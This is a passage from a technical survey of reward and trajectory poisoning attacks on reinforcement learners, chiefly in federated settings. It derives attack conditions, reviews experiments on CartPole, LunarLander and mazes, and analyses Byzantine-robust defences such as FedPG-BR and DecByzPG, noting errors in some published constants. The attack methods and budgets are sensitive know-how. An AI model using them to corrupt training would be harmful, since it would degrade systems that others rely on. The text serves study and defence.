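&\hat Q_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \hat Q_h(s,a)+m\ \text{ for all } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)\\
&\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\hat\beta_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\beta_h\\
&\|\hat\beta_h\|\le\sqrt d
\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires the value of the target action $\pi^\dagger(s)$ to exceed that of every alternative by at least $m$, where $\hat Q_h$ gives the action values under the false weights. The second keeps the reward of the target action unchanged, so the attacker doesn't alter any reward when the learner takes that action. The third limits the size of the false weights. The first two lines apply only to states that the target policy can reach. An attack that needs only a small total change to the rewards is possible against every no-regret learner if and only if $m^*$ is positive.

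A one-step example shows how a task can resist reward poisoning. A robot chooses a speed of 1, 2 or 3, and its learner assumes that reward is a linear function of speed. An attacker wants the robot to choose speed 2. On any line the learner fits, the value at 2 is the average of the values at 1 and 3, so speed 2 can at best tie with the better of the other two, a margin of zero. An attacker therefore cannot force the robot to choose speed 2 with only a small total change to the rewards.

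This protection depends on the learner as well as the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove the negative half of their result by showing that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists attack. A robot that kept a separate table entry for each speed would be misled by false penalties on speeds 1 and 3. For the borderline case $m^*=0$, their argument covers only attacks of the form given in the optimisation problem.

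The criterion was tested on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, with 100 labelled vulnerable and 100 labelled robust for each task. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones. The same task could receive either label, depending on which features the learner acquired. The failures are weaker evidence of robustness than the theorem because they cover only the particular attacks tried.

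### The attacker's problem in a federation

In the ten-client example, the malicious client must lower A and raise B by just over 5 each to outweigh the honest clients, which is ten times the change an attacker needs against a single learner.

Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, formulate the general problem. Suppose client $n$ is malicious and training lasts $T$ rounds. In an untargeted attack, it chooses false rewards $\hat r$ to solve

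$$\min_{\hat r}\ J_0(\theta^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat r^{\,t,q}-r^{\,t,q}\|\le\epsilon\ \text{ in every round } t \text{ and local step } q$$

where $J_0$ is the average of the clients' expected returns and $\theta^T$ is the final global policy. The remaining constraints are the usual steps of a training round, with client $n$ alone learning from $\hat r$.

Solving this exactly would require the attacker to predict how the other clients will respond over all the remaining rounds, and it cannot see their data. Ma and colleagues therefore use a greedy rule. At each step, the attacker computes how its own client's objective $J$ depends on the rewards, and moves them in the direction that lowers $J$ fastest:

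$$\hat r=r-\epsilon u,\qquad u=\frac{\nabla_r J}{\|\nabla_r J\|}$$

Because $u$ has length one, the attacker always spends the whole budget.

### Deriving the federated theorem

The theorem concerns one attacked round. Each client takes a single gradient step with learning rate $\lambda$, and the server averages the resulting policies. The false rewards can reach the new global policy $\theta^t$ only through client $n$'s step, which the average scales by $\lambda/n$. To first order, the attack therefore changes the global return by $-\epsilon\lambda B/n$, where

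$$B=\nabla J_0(\theta^t)^\top\,\big[\nabla_{r,\theta}J(\theta^{t-1},r)\big]\,u$$

The middle matrix converts a change in the rewards into a change in the client's policy gradient, and the first factor converts that into a change in the global return. $B$ is positive if the attack pushes the client's update in a direction that harms the federation.

The first-order estimate could be wrong for larger changes, so Ma and colleagues assume that the global return is smooth in the malicious client's rewards, with constant $L$. This means that its slope cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of change in the rewards. The standard inequality for smooth functions then bounds the poisoned return $\hat J_0$:

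$$\hat J_0\ \le\ J_0-\frac{\epsilon\lambda B}{n}+\frac{L\epsilon^2}{2}$$

The negative term is larger than the positive one when

$$0<\epsilon<\epsilon_+=\frac{2\lambda B}{nL}$$

So if $B$ is positive and the budget is below $\epsilon_+$, one poisoned client makes the global return in that round strictly lower than in a clean round.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' $\Delta_1$, which marks a region of safety, $\epsilon_+$ is a threshold below which damage is certain. The inequality doesn't guarantee damage above $\epsilon_+$, but an attacker with a larger budget can always stay below the threshold by using only part of it.

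### An error in the constant

The guaranteed drop is largest halfway to the threshold, at $\epsilon=\lambda B/(nL)$. Substituting this value gives

$$\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{n^2L}-\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{2n^2L}=\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{2n^2L}=\frac{L\,\epsilon_+^2}{8}$$

Ma and colleagues print $\epsilon_+^2/8$, without the factor $L$, which matches the expression with $L$ only if $L=1$. The units also show that a factor is missing, because $\epsilon_+^2$ has units of reward squared, while the drop in return has units of reward.

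In the two-action task with ten clients, $p=0.9$ and a learning rate of 1, if each client's objective is its expected reward, the smallest valid $L$ is about 0.000016 and $\epsilon_+$ is about 85. The corrected formula then guarantees a drop in return of up to 0.014, while the printed one gives 911, even though the return in this task can never fall by more than 1. The error does not affect the main claim that the return falls strictly below its clean value.

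### More clients

With $B$, $L$ and the learning rate fixed, the largest guaranteed drop is proportional to $1/n^2$, so doubling the number of clients reduces it to a quarter. Doubling the number of clients also halves the threshold $\epsilon_+$.

However, $L$ measures how the malicious client's rewards affect the global return, and averaging weakens that effect too. In the two-action task, doubling the clients from 10 to 20 divides the smallest valid $L$ by four. With this smaller $L$, the largest guaranteed drop stays at 0.014, but the budget needed to reach it doubles from about 43 to about 85.

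For an attacker with a small fixed budget, the first-order term dominates, so doubling the number of clients roughly halves the damage. With a budget of 1, the attack lowers the return by about 0.0007 in one round in a ten-client federation and by about 0.0003 in a twenty-client one. Extra clients protect against an attacker whose false rewards have a fixed limit, but help much less against one who can scale them up in proportion to the number of clients.

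### When the attack helps its victims

The condition that $B$ is positive does not always hold. The table applies the greedy rule with a budget of 1 to the two-action task, where the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B.

| Probability of A | False reward for A | False reward for B | Apparent lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | −0.99 | 1.88 |

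The attack lowers the reward most for whichever action the policy already favours, because that action contributes most to the client's return. At $p=0.9$, this hides most of A's advantage, and $B$ is positive. At $p=0.5$, the attack lowers both rewards equally, and $B$ is zero. At $p=0.1$, it lowers the bad action's reward more than the good action's, so $B$ is negative and the malicious client speeds up learning.

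Ma and colleagues analyse a different case, in which all clients share the same reward, a quadratic function of a single policy parameter. In this case, $B$ is positive if the curve bends upwards, or if the learning rate is so high that an honest step overshoots the peak. The curve bends downwards near a peak, so with ordinary step sizes $B$ is negative where training is meant to end.

### Beyond one averaged round

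The derivation assumes a single local step, which keeps it short. With several steps, false rewards also distort the experience that the malicious client collects later in the round, an effect that the formula for $B$ omits. The theorem also covers only one malicious client, although the optimisation problem in Ma and colleagues' preprint allows several.

The proof depends on plain averaging, which guarantees that any change in client $n$'s update moves the global policy. This may not hold under a robust aggregation rule such as the median. With exact gradients at $p=0.9$, the nine honest clients all send 0.09, so the median is 0.09 whatever the tenth client sends, and the attack has no effect. If the honest updates were noisier or more varied, the tenth client would have some influence on the median, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

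The drop is also relative to a clean round, so the policy can still improve in a poisoned one. In the ten-client example with a budget of 1, a clean round raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.9078 and a poisoned round raises it to 0.9071. The next clean round adds about 0.007, ten times what the attack removed. The theorem covers only the poisoned round, so it doesn't account for any later harm from a corrupted critic.

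Ma and colleagues call a single attacked round the worst case for the attacker and expect repeated attacks to do more damage. That is plausible, but proving it requires showing that $B$ stays positive as the policy changes, and in the two-action task it does not. With ten clients and small steps, a greedy attack with a budget below 10 only slows learning. A budget of 43 holds $p$ at about 0.58, and no budget pushes it below 0.5, where the attack would begin to help learning. A client that instead made action B look better than action A could drive $p$ towards zero with a budget of just over 7.

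## Simulated attacks through rewards and trajectories

The theorem on federated reward poisoning covers a single round with one local step per client. Ma and colleagues also ran their greedy attack on simulated control tasks for 200 rounds, with several local steps per round. In the main experiments, one client falsified its rewards in every round, and the server averaged the clients' policies without any defence.

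All clients trained on copies of the same task. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. InvertedPendulum is similar, but the agent also chooses how hard to push. In LunarLander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the agent controls a legged robot and earns rewards for moving forward. After each round, Ma and colleagues ran the global policy for 100 test episodes and recorded its average return. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

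The experiments used two learning algorithms. Vanilla policy gradient (VPG) works much like REINFORCE and has no critic here. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has a critic and limits how far one update can change the probability of an action.

The preprint by Ma and colleagues gives 50 local steps per round, but the journal version gives 5. With 5 steps, the attacker could use its full budget 1,000 times during training, compared with 10,000 times with 50.

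### What the attack budget allows

Ma and colleagues measure the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of the squared reward changes in one local step, so the budget applies to the whole sequence of rewards. They use a budget of 1 for a cautious attacker, because one action in CartPole can earn at most one point, and a budget of 100 for an attacker who is almost indifferent to how large the changes are.

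The greedy rule makes the largest changes to the rewards that most affect the client's objective. If the objective is the total reward of one CartPole episode lasting $H$ steps, every reward matters equally, so the attacker lowers each one by $\epsilon/\sqrt H$ and the total falls by $\epsilon\sqrt H$.

| Steps before the pole falls | True total | False total, budget 1 | False total, budget 100 |
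|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | −900 |
| 300 | 300 | 283 | −1,432 |

With a budget of 1, a long episode still scores better than a short one, so the false rewards only weaken the incentive to keep the pole balanced. With a budget of 100, the client scores best by dropping the pole immediately. This example shows only the scale of the two budgets. The actual VPG and PPO objectives also depend on action probabilities, so the real attack can lower some rewards more than others.

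The effect of a given budget depends on the task's reward scale. A successful landing in LunarLander earns a bonus of 100 points, so a budget of 100 is just enough to cancel the bonus for one landing. In CartPole, where every true reward is 1, the same budget produces rewards that could not occur. The client's own software could reject such values before training if the attacker controls only a sensor, but an attacker who controls the client can bypass that check.

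### Why the attacker keeps two critics

PPO evaluates an action by its advantage, which is the reward plus the discounted predicted return from the next state, minus the predicted return from the current state. An attacker needs accurate predictions to tell which actions benefit the client.

In the gate task, suppose the robot enters the gate half the time and takes action A behind it with probability 0.9. Without discounting, the state behind the gate is worth 0.9 and the junction is worth 0.7, so entering has an advantage of +0.2. If the attacker lowers every reward behind the gate by five points, a critic trained on the false rewards estimates these values as −4.1 and −1.8, which gives entering an advantage of −2.3. An attacker that relied on this critic would mistake entering for the worse choice and could aim its next false rewards at the wrong action.

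Ma and colleagues' attacker relies on a private critic, which it trains on the true rewards. In each local step, the malicious client acts under its current policy and records what happened. It uses the private critic to calculate the true objective, then works out which reward changes would lower it fastest. It trains only its policy and public critic on the false rewards.

At the end of the round, the client sends the server its policy and public critic. The client replaces both with the server's averages at the start of the next round, but it keeps its private critic. The private critic can therefore keep learning throughout training, even if each round is too short to train a good one.

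In the preprint, Ma and colleagues compared this attack on PPO with a version that used one critic. The attacker used that critic to choose the false rewards and also trained it on them, and the server's average replaced it every round. The attack with two critics did more damage. However, the private critic, unlike the single critic, learns from true rewards and carries over from one round to the next, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

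### How large a group one client could poison

With a budget of 1, a single malicious client could poison only small federations. Under VPG, Ma and colleagues report success with up to four clients on CartPole and Hopper, and up to three on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. These totals include the attacker. On CartPole, the attack failed with five clients. Under PPO, the largest federation the attack poisoned had three clients on InvertedPendulum and four on the other tasks shown.

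The return under attack fell further below the return from clean training as the rounds went on. The gap appeared earlier and more consistently under PPO than under VPG. Ma and colleagues published these returns only as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how much the attack reduced the return. The preprint describes a very clear gap for VPG on CartPole but a less clear one on InvertedPendulum, where the returns were also less consistent.

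The main figures show only the largest federation that the attack could poison in each task. This is a useful estimate of the attack's reach, but it may be slightly too high because, when results are noisy, choosing the largest federation with a visible gap favours cases where chance helped the attacker. The figures also leave out the larger federations where the attack failed, so they don't show whether the damage disappeared suddenly or gradually.

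Ma and colleagues compared their attack with two simpler ones. The random baseline subtracts a random amount between zero and the budget from each reward. With 300 rewards and a budget of 1, the Euclidean distance between the false and true rewards is about ten, which is ten times the limit on the greedy attack. Even so, random noise did much less damage. In CartPole, each step still earns half a point on average, so balancing for longer still increases the total reward.

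The other baseline adapts VA2C-P, the attack that Sun and colleagues designed for a single learner. Ma and colleagues argue that it works less well in a federation because the attacker's critic restarts every round and has only a few local steps to learn. With PPO, both baselines left returns close to those of clean training. This supports the claim that the choice of false rewards matters, at least when the attacker makes up a quarter or a third of the clients.

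### More attackers and larger budgets

The proportion of malicious clients mattered more than the total number of clients. On CartPole with VPG, Ma and colleagues increased the federation from 4 to 100 clients while keeping a quarter of them malicious, each with a budget of 1. The attack remained effective throughout.

Averaging explains this result. One malicious client in four has the same total weight as 25 in 100, so the two groups shift the average equally if they send similar updates. However, the experiment covers only one proportion of malicious clients and one task, so it does not show how much damage a tenth or a third of the clients would do in a large federation.

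A larger budget can make up for controlling a smaller share of the clients. With a budget of 100, a single malicious client poisoned VPG federations of up to 100 clients. At 100 clients, the ratio of budget to clients is 1, compared with 0.25 for an attacker with a budget of 1 among four clients. This result is not surprising, because the first-order estimate behind Ma and colleagues' theorem depends on the same ratio.

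The large-budget tests used only VPG, in which exaggerated rewards produce larger updates. PPO's objective gives no further gain for changing an action's probability beyond a set limit, so multiplying the rewards by 100 may have much less than 100 times the effect.

### Steering the policy towards one action

Ma and colleagues also tested targeted attacks on VPG federations, in which the attacker tried to make the global policy always choose the same action. In CartPole, the target action was a push in one direction, and in LunarLander it was firing no engine. In InvertedPendulum, it was the strongest possible push in one direction, and in HalfCheetah it was zero force at all six joints.

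For CartPole and LunarLander, Ma and colleagues measured how often the global policy chose the target action. For the other two tasks, they measured how close the policy's actions came to the target. In all four tasks, the attack moved the policy nearer to the target than clean training did.

These targets are easy to describe, but they would also be easy to notice. A cart that always pushes in one direction soon drops its pole, so a server that measured the average return would record a decline. The experiments do not test subtler attacks, such as steering delivery robots down one toll road.

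### Reversed goals in twelve mazes

Whereas the clients in Ma and colleagues' experiments all face the same task, Anwar and Raychowdhury (2021), in *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries*, gave each of twelve clients a different maze. A client can see only whether each of the four neighbouring squares is free, deadly or the goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering a deadly square, with a small reward for moving closer to the goal and a small penalty for moving further away. The global policy is a table with separate parameters for each possible view.

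One client tried to stop the others from reaching their goals, using one of three attacks. In the attack closest to reward poisoning, it trained a policy to minimise the return in its own maze, which is the same as reversing the sign of every reward. The other two attacks forged updates. In one, the client sent random parameters. In the other, called AdAMInG, it used earlier exchanges with the server to estimate the other clients' average policy, then sent an update designed to cancel it.

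Anwar and Raychowdhury measured how much each attack reduced the honest clients' success rate, the proportion of attempts in which they reached the goal. When the malicious client multiplied its parameters by the number of honest clients (eleven), all three attacks reduced the success rate by more than 96 per cent. Without multiplication, AdAMInG still reduced it by 98 per cent, and the other two attacks were about half as effective. Reversing the goal was only slightly more effective than sending random parameters.

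At higher learning rates, reversing the goal became even less effective than sending random parameters. The malicious client could learn bad actions only for views that occurred in its own maze, so it did not change the parameters for other views. Reward poisoning has the same limit when the policy is a table, because a false reward cannot affect a state the client never reaches. In a neural network, states share parameters, so damage can spread to states the attacker has not visited.

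The strong effect of random parameters comes partly from averaging whole policies instead of updates. Suppose eleven honest clients start a round from $\theta$ and each add the same step $g$, while the twelfth sends only zeros. The new global policy is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{11}{12}(\theta+g)$$

If $g$ stays constant, training stalls at $\theta=11g$. If the twelfth client sends the negative of the honest average, training stalls at $5g$. If it sends eleven times that, the global parameters fall to zero. In this type of policy, zero parameters make all actions equally likely, so each attack keeps the policy closer to random choice. A larger honest step raises the point where training stalls. This agrees with Anwar and Raychowdhury's finding that all the attacks weakened as the learning rate rose.

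A client with false rewards that otherwise followed the procedure would do less damage in this calculation. It would start each round from the global policy and send $\theta-g$. The average would then be

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{11(\theta+g)+(\theta-g)}{12}=\theta+\frac{10}{12}g$$

Training would run a sixth slower but would not stop. Anwar and Raychowdhury instead assume that the attacker trains the reversed-goal policy separately, which makes it roughly the opposite of the honest policy. Their result therefore probably overstates what reversed rewards alone could do.

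### Clients that act at random

Sending random parameters is different from taking random actions, which is a form of trajectory poisoning even if the client records everything truthfully.

In the two-action task, a client that acts at random takes each action half the time, whatever the value of $p$. Its expected update is

$$\frac12(1-p)\,r_A-\frac12\,p\,r_B$$

With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the random client's update is always positive. At $p=0.01$, it is 0.495, fifty times the honest update of 0.0099. The random client therefore helps the policy recover, because it keeps trying A after the honest clients have almost stopped.

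If the rewards are instead 2 and 1, the gap between the actions is the same, so the honest gradient does not change. But the random client's update becomes $(2-3p)/2$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds two thirds. With nine honest clients, $p$ settles at 0.95 instead of approaching 1.

The extra point that both actions earn causes this harm. The point's effects cancel on average when clients follow the policy, but when a client acts randomly, they push the policy towards equal probabilities. Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes this push and makes the random client helpful again. The effect of random actions therefore depends on the baseline as well as the number of faulty clients.

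In longer tasks such as CartPole, a client that pushes the cart at random soon drops the pole, so it mostly records states that a skilled policy rarely visits. Those records may be useful early in training, when every client drops the pole, but they contain little information about how to balance it for hundreds of steps.

### Choosing which states to attack

Zheng and Chen studied whether an attacker gains by interfering only in certain states. Their attack, V-BSA, looks for states where the policy is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

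The two-action task shows why these states are attractive targets. A small change in the parameter $z$ changes the probability of A by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount, so the same change in $z$ has about 25 times as much effect at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.01$.

In V-BSA, the malicious client forges its update rather than falsifying rewards. It first computes an honest update, then adds a push towards a chosen action in the selected states, and adjusts the result so that it stays similar in size to the client's honest updates. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about reward poisoning.

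Zheng and Chen tested the timing of the attack on LunarLander, where a return of 200 counts as success. Of the 30 clients, 10 were malicious, and the server used a robust aggregation rule. They measured degradation, the return after clean training minus the return after the attack. The table gives the degradation in three fixed versions of the task.

| States attacked | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean | Median |
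|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain, about 5.7% | 148.17 | 137.48 | 370.59 | 218.75 | 148.17 |
| Random, about 7.2% | 197.86 | 59.25 | 90.64 | 115.92 | 90.64 |
| Random, 15% | −15.89 | 50.01 | 273.79 | 102.64 | 50.01 |
| All | −4.28 | 36.65 | 49.78 | 27.38 | 36.65 |

On average, choosing uncertain states did 1.89 times as much damage as choosing a similar number at random, but in version 1, random choice did more damage. Most of the difference in the averages comes from version 3. Without it, mean damage would be about 143 for uncertain states and 129 for random ones.

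Chance also has a large effect. Zheng and Chen report a separate run on version 1 in which the attacker chose about 5.7 per cent of states at random. Degradation in that run was 91.99, compared with 197.86 for the random attack in the table. The difference of about 106 points is slightly larger than the gap of 103 between the means for uncertain and random states. The results suggest that timing matters, but three versions of one task are too few to establish how much.

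Attacking every state did the least damage on average. One likely reason is that V-BSA limits the overall size of the update, so spreading the change across all states alters each one less. The server may also have filtered out more of these updates. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Zheng and Chen checked whether uncertain states were easier to influence. For two actions, they proved that entropy ranks states in the same order as a standard measure of sensitivity, provided the network responds equally strongly in every state. The proof does not extend to LunarLander, which has four actions, so they added small disturbances to the observed states and measured how much the policy's choices changed. The median change was 1.62 in selected states and 0.24 in the others. However, the measure as they define it cannot exceed 1, so at least one of the published figures must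 be on a different scale.

Zheng and Chen also describe how a few wrong decisions can lead to a failed landing. In this experiment, the server trained five policies on separate groups of clients and let them vote on each action. In one episode, two policies voted to fire the main engine during the descent, two voted to fire nothing, and one voted to fire a side engine. The tie was resolved in favour of firing nothing, and the craft later crashed with a return of −207. The clean policies scored +213 in the corresponding episode. Zheng and Chen attribute the crash to the missed burn, but 38 per cent of the decisions in the attacked test runs ended in ties, so other errors probably contributed.

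The effect of V-BSA also depended on the task. The attacker controlled a third of the 30 clients, and the server averaged all of them with no defence. Under these conditions, the attack lowered the return by 351 points on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing itself upwards. On LunarLander, however, the attacked policies scored 57 points higher on average than the clean ones.

Selecting states by entropy worked poorly when actions were continuous, such as a robot's choice of steering angle. Depending on how the policy represented its uncertainty, entropy was either identical in every state or high in almost all of them. Zheng and Chen tested fixed and adjustable attack strengths on LunarLander with continuous actions. With a fixed strength, the attacked policies scored higher than the clean ones in two of three versions. With an adjustable strength, the attack lowered the return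 by about 82 points in two versions but raised it by 34 in the third.

A reward poisoner could also save its budget for uncertain states, but it would have less control. V-BSA can push directly towards one action in one state, while a false reward in that state also affects the credit given to other actions. Ma and colleagues' greedy rule concentrates on rewards that affect the client's objective, which may not be the rewards in uncertain states. They did not test whether choosing states by uncertainty would strengthen their attack.

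## Defences with mathematical guarantees

Most of the attacks above targeted a server that simply averaged its clients' updates. Several researchers have designed defences and proved that training still works when some clients are malicious. Their proofs cover false rewards without modelling them, because they assume that a Byzantine client can send any message.

For the same reason, the attack budget does not appear in these proofs. They assume a limit on how many clients are malicious, but not on how false those clients' reports can be. The guarantees therefore cover one badly tampered client but not a small error that every client shares. If all five delivery firms buy the same faulty scanner, all five count as malicious and none of the guarantees apply.

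### Filtering gradients by distance

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR to keep gradients that lie close together and drop the rest. In each round, every client runs $B$ trips under the global policy and sends its estimated gradient. The server then does the following:

1. It finds the gradients that have more than half of all gradients within a distance $D$ of them.
2. It averages these and takes the one nearest to the average as its reference.
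3. It keeps every gradient within $D$ of the reference and averages those.

The threshold is

$$D=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V=2\log\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

where $\sigma$ is the furthest that the gradient from a single trip can lie from the true gradient, $n$ is the number of clients, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that honest gradients spread further than $D$. More trips bring honest gradients closer together, so the threshold shrinks as $B$ grows. With ten clients, 64 trips each and the largest $\delta$ that the theorem allows, $D$ is about $1.2\sigma$. If the server keeps fewer gradients than there are honest clients, it repeats the procedure with a threshold of $2\sigma$, the furthest apart that two honest gradients can be.

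Fan and colleagues state that the filter never removes an honest gradient, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a policy has one parameter, the true gradient is 0, the threshold is 2 and four of ten clients are malicious. Two honest clients send −1 and four send +1, so no two of them differ by more than 2. Three malicious clients send 3 and the fourth sends 1.22 (exactly 11/9). Each gradient is within 2 of more than five gradients, counting itself, and the average of all ten is 1.22, so the fourth malicious client's gradient becomes the reference. The two honest gradients at −1 are 2.22 away from it, so the server drops them. Any malicious gradient that survives still lies within $2.5D$ of the true gradient, which limits its influence, but the constants in the published bound may need correcting.

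After filtering, the server takes a random number of steps using trips of its own. If $\mu$ is the filtered average, $\theta$ the policy at the start of the round and $\theta'$ the current one, each step follows

$$v=\mu+\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big[g_j(\theta')-\omega_j\,g_j(\theta)\big]$$

The server runs $b$ trips under $\theta'$, and $g_j$ is the gradient from trip $j$. The weight $\omega_j$ is the probability of that trip under $\theta$ divided by its probability under $\theta'$, which corrects for using trips from one policy to estimate the gradient of another. The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the round began. Both parts use the same trips, so most of their noise cancels while the two policies are similar, which is called variance reduction. On average, the server runs about as many trips per round as one client does.

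### What FedPG-BR guarantees

After $T$ rounds, the server picks one of its policies at random. Fan and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the gradient at that policy is at most

$$\frac{2\Psi\,[J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)]}{TB^{1/3}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2nB}+\frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2V}{(1-\alpha)^2B}$$

The first term depends on the gap between the initial return $J(\theta_0)$ and the best return $J(\theta^*)$, and shrinks with more rounds. The constant $\Psi$ depends on how smooth the problem is. The middle term is the honest clients' sampling noise, which falls with more clients or trips. The last term is the damage that a share $\alpha$ of malicious clients can do. It falls with more trips but not with more clients. With ten clients, three of them malicious, and 64 trips each, the last term is about 240 times as large as the sampling noise.

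To bring the squared length below a target $\xi$, each client needs a number of trips of order

$$\frac{1}{\xi^{5/3}n^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\xi^{5/3}}$$

The left term is the total when every client is honest, and having eight times as many clients cuts it to a quarter. The right term is the amount added by malicious clients. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$, for example with 10 malicious clients out of 100. Above that share, adding clients reduces the total only slightly unless a smaller share of the new clients is malicious.

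The proof requires fewer than half of the clients to be malicious and all honest clients to have copies of the same environment. It also assumes that no trip exceeds the limit $\sigma$ and that the weights $\omega_j$ vary only by a limited amount. Experiments do not always meet these conditions. When Fang and colleagues ran FedPG-BR with 30 clients and 16 trips each, they set $\delta$ to 0.6, while the theorem requires at most 1/2,400.

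A small gradient also does not imply a good policy. In the two-action task, a policy that chooses the better action with probability 0.01 has a gradient of 0.0099, whose square is below 0.0001. If an attacker drove the policy there, the policy would satisfy the guarantee for $\xi=0.0001$ while choosing the worse action 99% of the time.

### The server's own environment

Ma and colleagues object that FedPG-BR works only if the server has access to an environment. A server that coordinates hospitals, for example, lacks this access because it treats no patients. In *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024), Ganesh, Chen and colleagues add that federated learning generally rules out sampling at the server because it could leak private data.

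The objection applies more to the variance reduction than to the filter, which uses only the clients' gradients. On the server's first step of a round, $\theta'$ equals $\theta$, so the bracket is zero and the step is $\mu$. A server that stopped after this step would need no environment, provided it could obtain $\sigma$ some other way, and Fan and colleagues suggest estimating it at the server. It would lose the faster rate, since ordinary policy gradient needs on the order of $1/\xi^2$ trips instead of $1/\xi^{5/3}$.

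A simulator could also replace the real environment, but if it differs from the clients' environments, the server's corrections shift the policy towards the simulated task. Ma and colleagues' own defence, in which the server test-runs every submitted policy, also needs an environment.

### Convergence to the best return

Ganesh and colleagues' algorithm, Res-NHARPG, does not need the server to sample trajectories. Each client keeps a running estimate of the gradient and, in every round, samples one trajectory under the current global policy and another under a random mixture of the current and previous policies. It uses second derivatives from the second trajectory to estimate how the gradient has changed since the last round. It adds this change to its old estimate, mixes in the gradient from the first trajectory and sends the result to the server. The server combines the clients' estimates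 with a robust aggregation rule and takes a step of preset length in the resulting direction, so a malicious client can affect only the direction of the step.

The theorem bounds how far the final policy's return falls short of the best possible return $J^*$:

$$J^*-J(\theta_T)\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log T}+\lambda\sqrt{\log(nT)}\Big]$$

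The constant $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures the error in approximating the best policy with the chosen type of policy, and it is small for large neural networks. The factor $C$ depends on the task and the type of policy. The first term in the brackets is sampling noise, and the term with $\lambda$ is the effect of the malicious clients. An aggregation rule has constant $\lambda$ if the distance between its result and the average of the honest updates is always at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest updates.

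This guarantee is stronger than one of a small gradient. The policy that picks the better action once in 100 trips falls 0.99 short of the best return, so it would not satisfy the guarantee. But the proof gets this result partly by assuming that such policies don't occur. It requires that a change to the parameters in any direction alters the action probabilities by at least some minimum amount, $\mu_F$. In the two-action task this amount is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1, so no positive minimum holds for every policy. If training kept $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99, the assumption would hold with $\mu_F=0.0099$. The main error terms are proportional to $1/\mu_F$, so they would be about 25 times as large as with $\mu_F=0.25$, the value at $p=0.5$, and compensating would take roughly 640 times as many rounds.

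Ganesh and colleagues conclude that with the best aggregation rules, adding clients speeds up training almost as much as it would without malicious clients, as long as no more than about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. They include the trimmed mean among these rules. However, its $\lambda$ contains a factor that grows with the number of parameters, up to about $2\sqrt n$, and their conclusion treats this factor as a constant. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, $\lambda$ is about 0.11 for a single parameter and 2.1 for a network of 10,000 parameters.

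Minimum-diameter averaging avoids the factor. It averages the group of updates that lie closest together, with as many members as there are honest clients. An exhaustive search for that group checks 120 combinations when three of ten clients are malicious, but about 17 trillion when ten of 100 are.

The running estimates also change which clients count as honest. FedPG-BR's clients start afresh each round, so a client whose sensor fails for a day counts as malicious only on that day. In Res-NHARPG, a gradient from a poisoned round still has a weight of $1/t$ in the client's estimate at round $t$, so the proof has to treat that client as malicious throughout training.

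### Replacing the server

All of these proofs trust the server. Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, first designed a central algorithm, ByzPG, which replaces FedPG-BR's hard limit on every trip with a limit on the average squared error. They then removed the server to obtain DecByzPG, in which each client keeps its own copy of the policy. One round has four steps:

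1. The clients use a shared random seed to decide whether to run a large or a small batch of trips.
2. Each client runs its trips and sends all the others an estimate of the gradient. After a small batch, it estimates only the change since the last round and adds that to the previous update.
3. Each client applies a robust aggregation rule to the estimates it received and updates its copy.
4. The clients exchange their copies several times to bring them close together.

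The exchanges are necessary because a malicious client can send different numbers to different recipients. It might send +16 to one firm and −16 to another, and the two firms would then compute different policies. The agreement protocol halves the maximum distance between the honest copies with each exchange, so ten exchanges reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial value. The protocol also limits how far their average can move. It requires a lot of communication, since every client sends its whole policy to every other client in each exchange, which takes 156 messages per exchange with 13 clients.

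DecByzPG tolerates fewer than a quarter of clients being malicious, or three out of 13. Jordan and colleagues measure accuracy by the length of the gradient instead of its square. In terms of the squared length $\xi$ used above, each client needs a number of trips of order

$$\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\xi^2}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n\,\xi^2}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n^{1/2}\xi^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{n\,\xi^{3/2}}$$

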